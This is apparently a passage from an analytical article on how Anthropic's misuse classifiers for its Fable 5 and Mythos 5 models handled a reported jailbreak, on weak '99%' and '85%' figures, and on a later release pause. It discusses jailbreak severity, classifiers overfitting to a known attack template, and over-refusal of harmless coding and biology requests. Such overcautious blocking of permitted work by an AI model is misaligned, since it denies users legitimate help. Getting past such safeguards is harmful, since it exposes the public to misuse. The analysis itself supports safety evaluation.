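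The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* makes the best argument for taking the report seriously. Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily bypass them, the public version could be nearly as dangerous as the model without safeguards, and a government might reasonably step in.

Anthropic replied that nearly all new releases would stop if every model had to be withdrawn over one narrow jailbreak. That is probably right. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates the model, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But a narrow jailbreak is more worrying in a model with stronger hidden abilities,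 so narrow jailbreaks can't all be ignored.

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people could discover it

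The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's account is accurate, but high on the first two if the officials are right. Independent testers could settle much of this disagreement by running the technique on a wider range of tasks.

### A classifier that blocks "over 99%"

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong".

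Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how much they differed. A tester would need about 300 independent attempts, all blocked, to show with 95% confidence that a classifier blocks at least 99% of attempts. Repeats of one prompt on the same piece of software wouldn't count as independent.

A larger sample would still cover only one known technique, which Anthropic had when it trained the classifier. The classifier may have learned the technique's wording, as a Granite Guardian model seems to have done with a known template in Bassani and Sanchez's study. To check, testers would need to use variations of the technique that weren't in the training data. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other attacks or how often it blocks harmless requests.

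Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, but gave no rate. *False Positives*, an article on the German IT site it-daily.net, describes developers' complaints after the return. In one case, a request to scan source code for unused lines made Fable 5 switch to Opus. Words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could also trigger a switch or a block. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, so this looks like the reaction to alarming words that XSTest measures in chat models. These are individual reports and can't show how common the problem was.

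Anthropic said the bypass had reached only routine defensive work, which fell within what it calls a safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. If so, the new classifier prevented little harm, and its main effect for most users was more interruptions. If the officials were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, blocking one version of it was a weak reason to lift the restrictions.

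The government doesn't seem to have relied on the 99% figure alone. Lutnick said publicly that officials had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that he also wrote to Anthropic, citing its agreement to work on protocols for current and future models and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

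### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new one sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model in the company's tests. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

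This was an improvement for users, because most of the requests that the classifier stopped flagging were probably harmless. But the 85% figure doesn't show whether the classifier also stopped flagging some harmful ones. Suppose the old version flagged 10,000 biology requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new one flags 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 50 harmful requests or none of them.

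Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate. Part of the reduction comes from the new rules, which allow requests that the old ones prohibited. To separate this effect from any change in accuracy, Anthropic could run both versions on the same requests, labelled under the new rules, and report both misses and false alarms.

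The right amount of blocking also depends on the main model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions put to Opus 5 don't trigger a switch to another model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. For the later Fable 5.1, which had stronger cyber abilities than Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. It also reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less serious ones.

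### The November release pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

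Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. No specific incident prompted that delay, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, whereas the release pause depends on the classifiers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a very broad biology classifier because, it said in August, refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. By pausing in November, the company reversed that choice and accepted a delay. A broad classifier helps only if it also catches disguised requests, and a more capable model makes each miss more dangerous, so Anthropic may have decided that blocking more harmless requests was no longer enough. The company did not say in its brief explanation whether the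 problem was misses, false alarms or both.

The decision works like a release gate, but Anthropic hasn't published a passing threshold or the test results that fell short of it. Without both, outsiders won't be able to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough when the company resumes releases.
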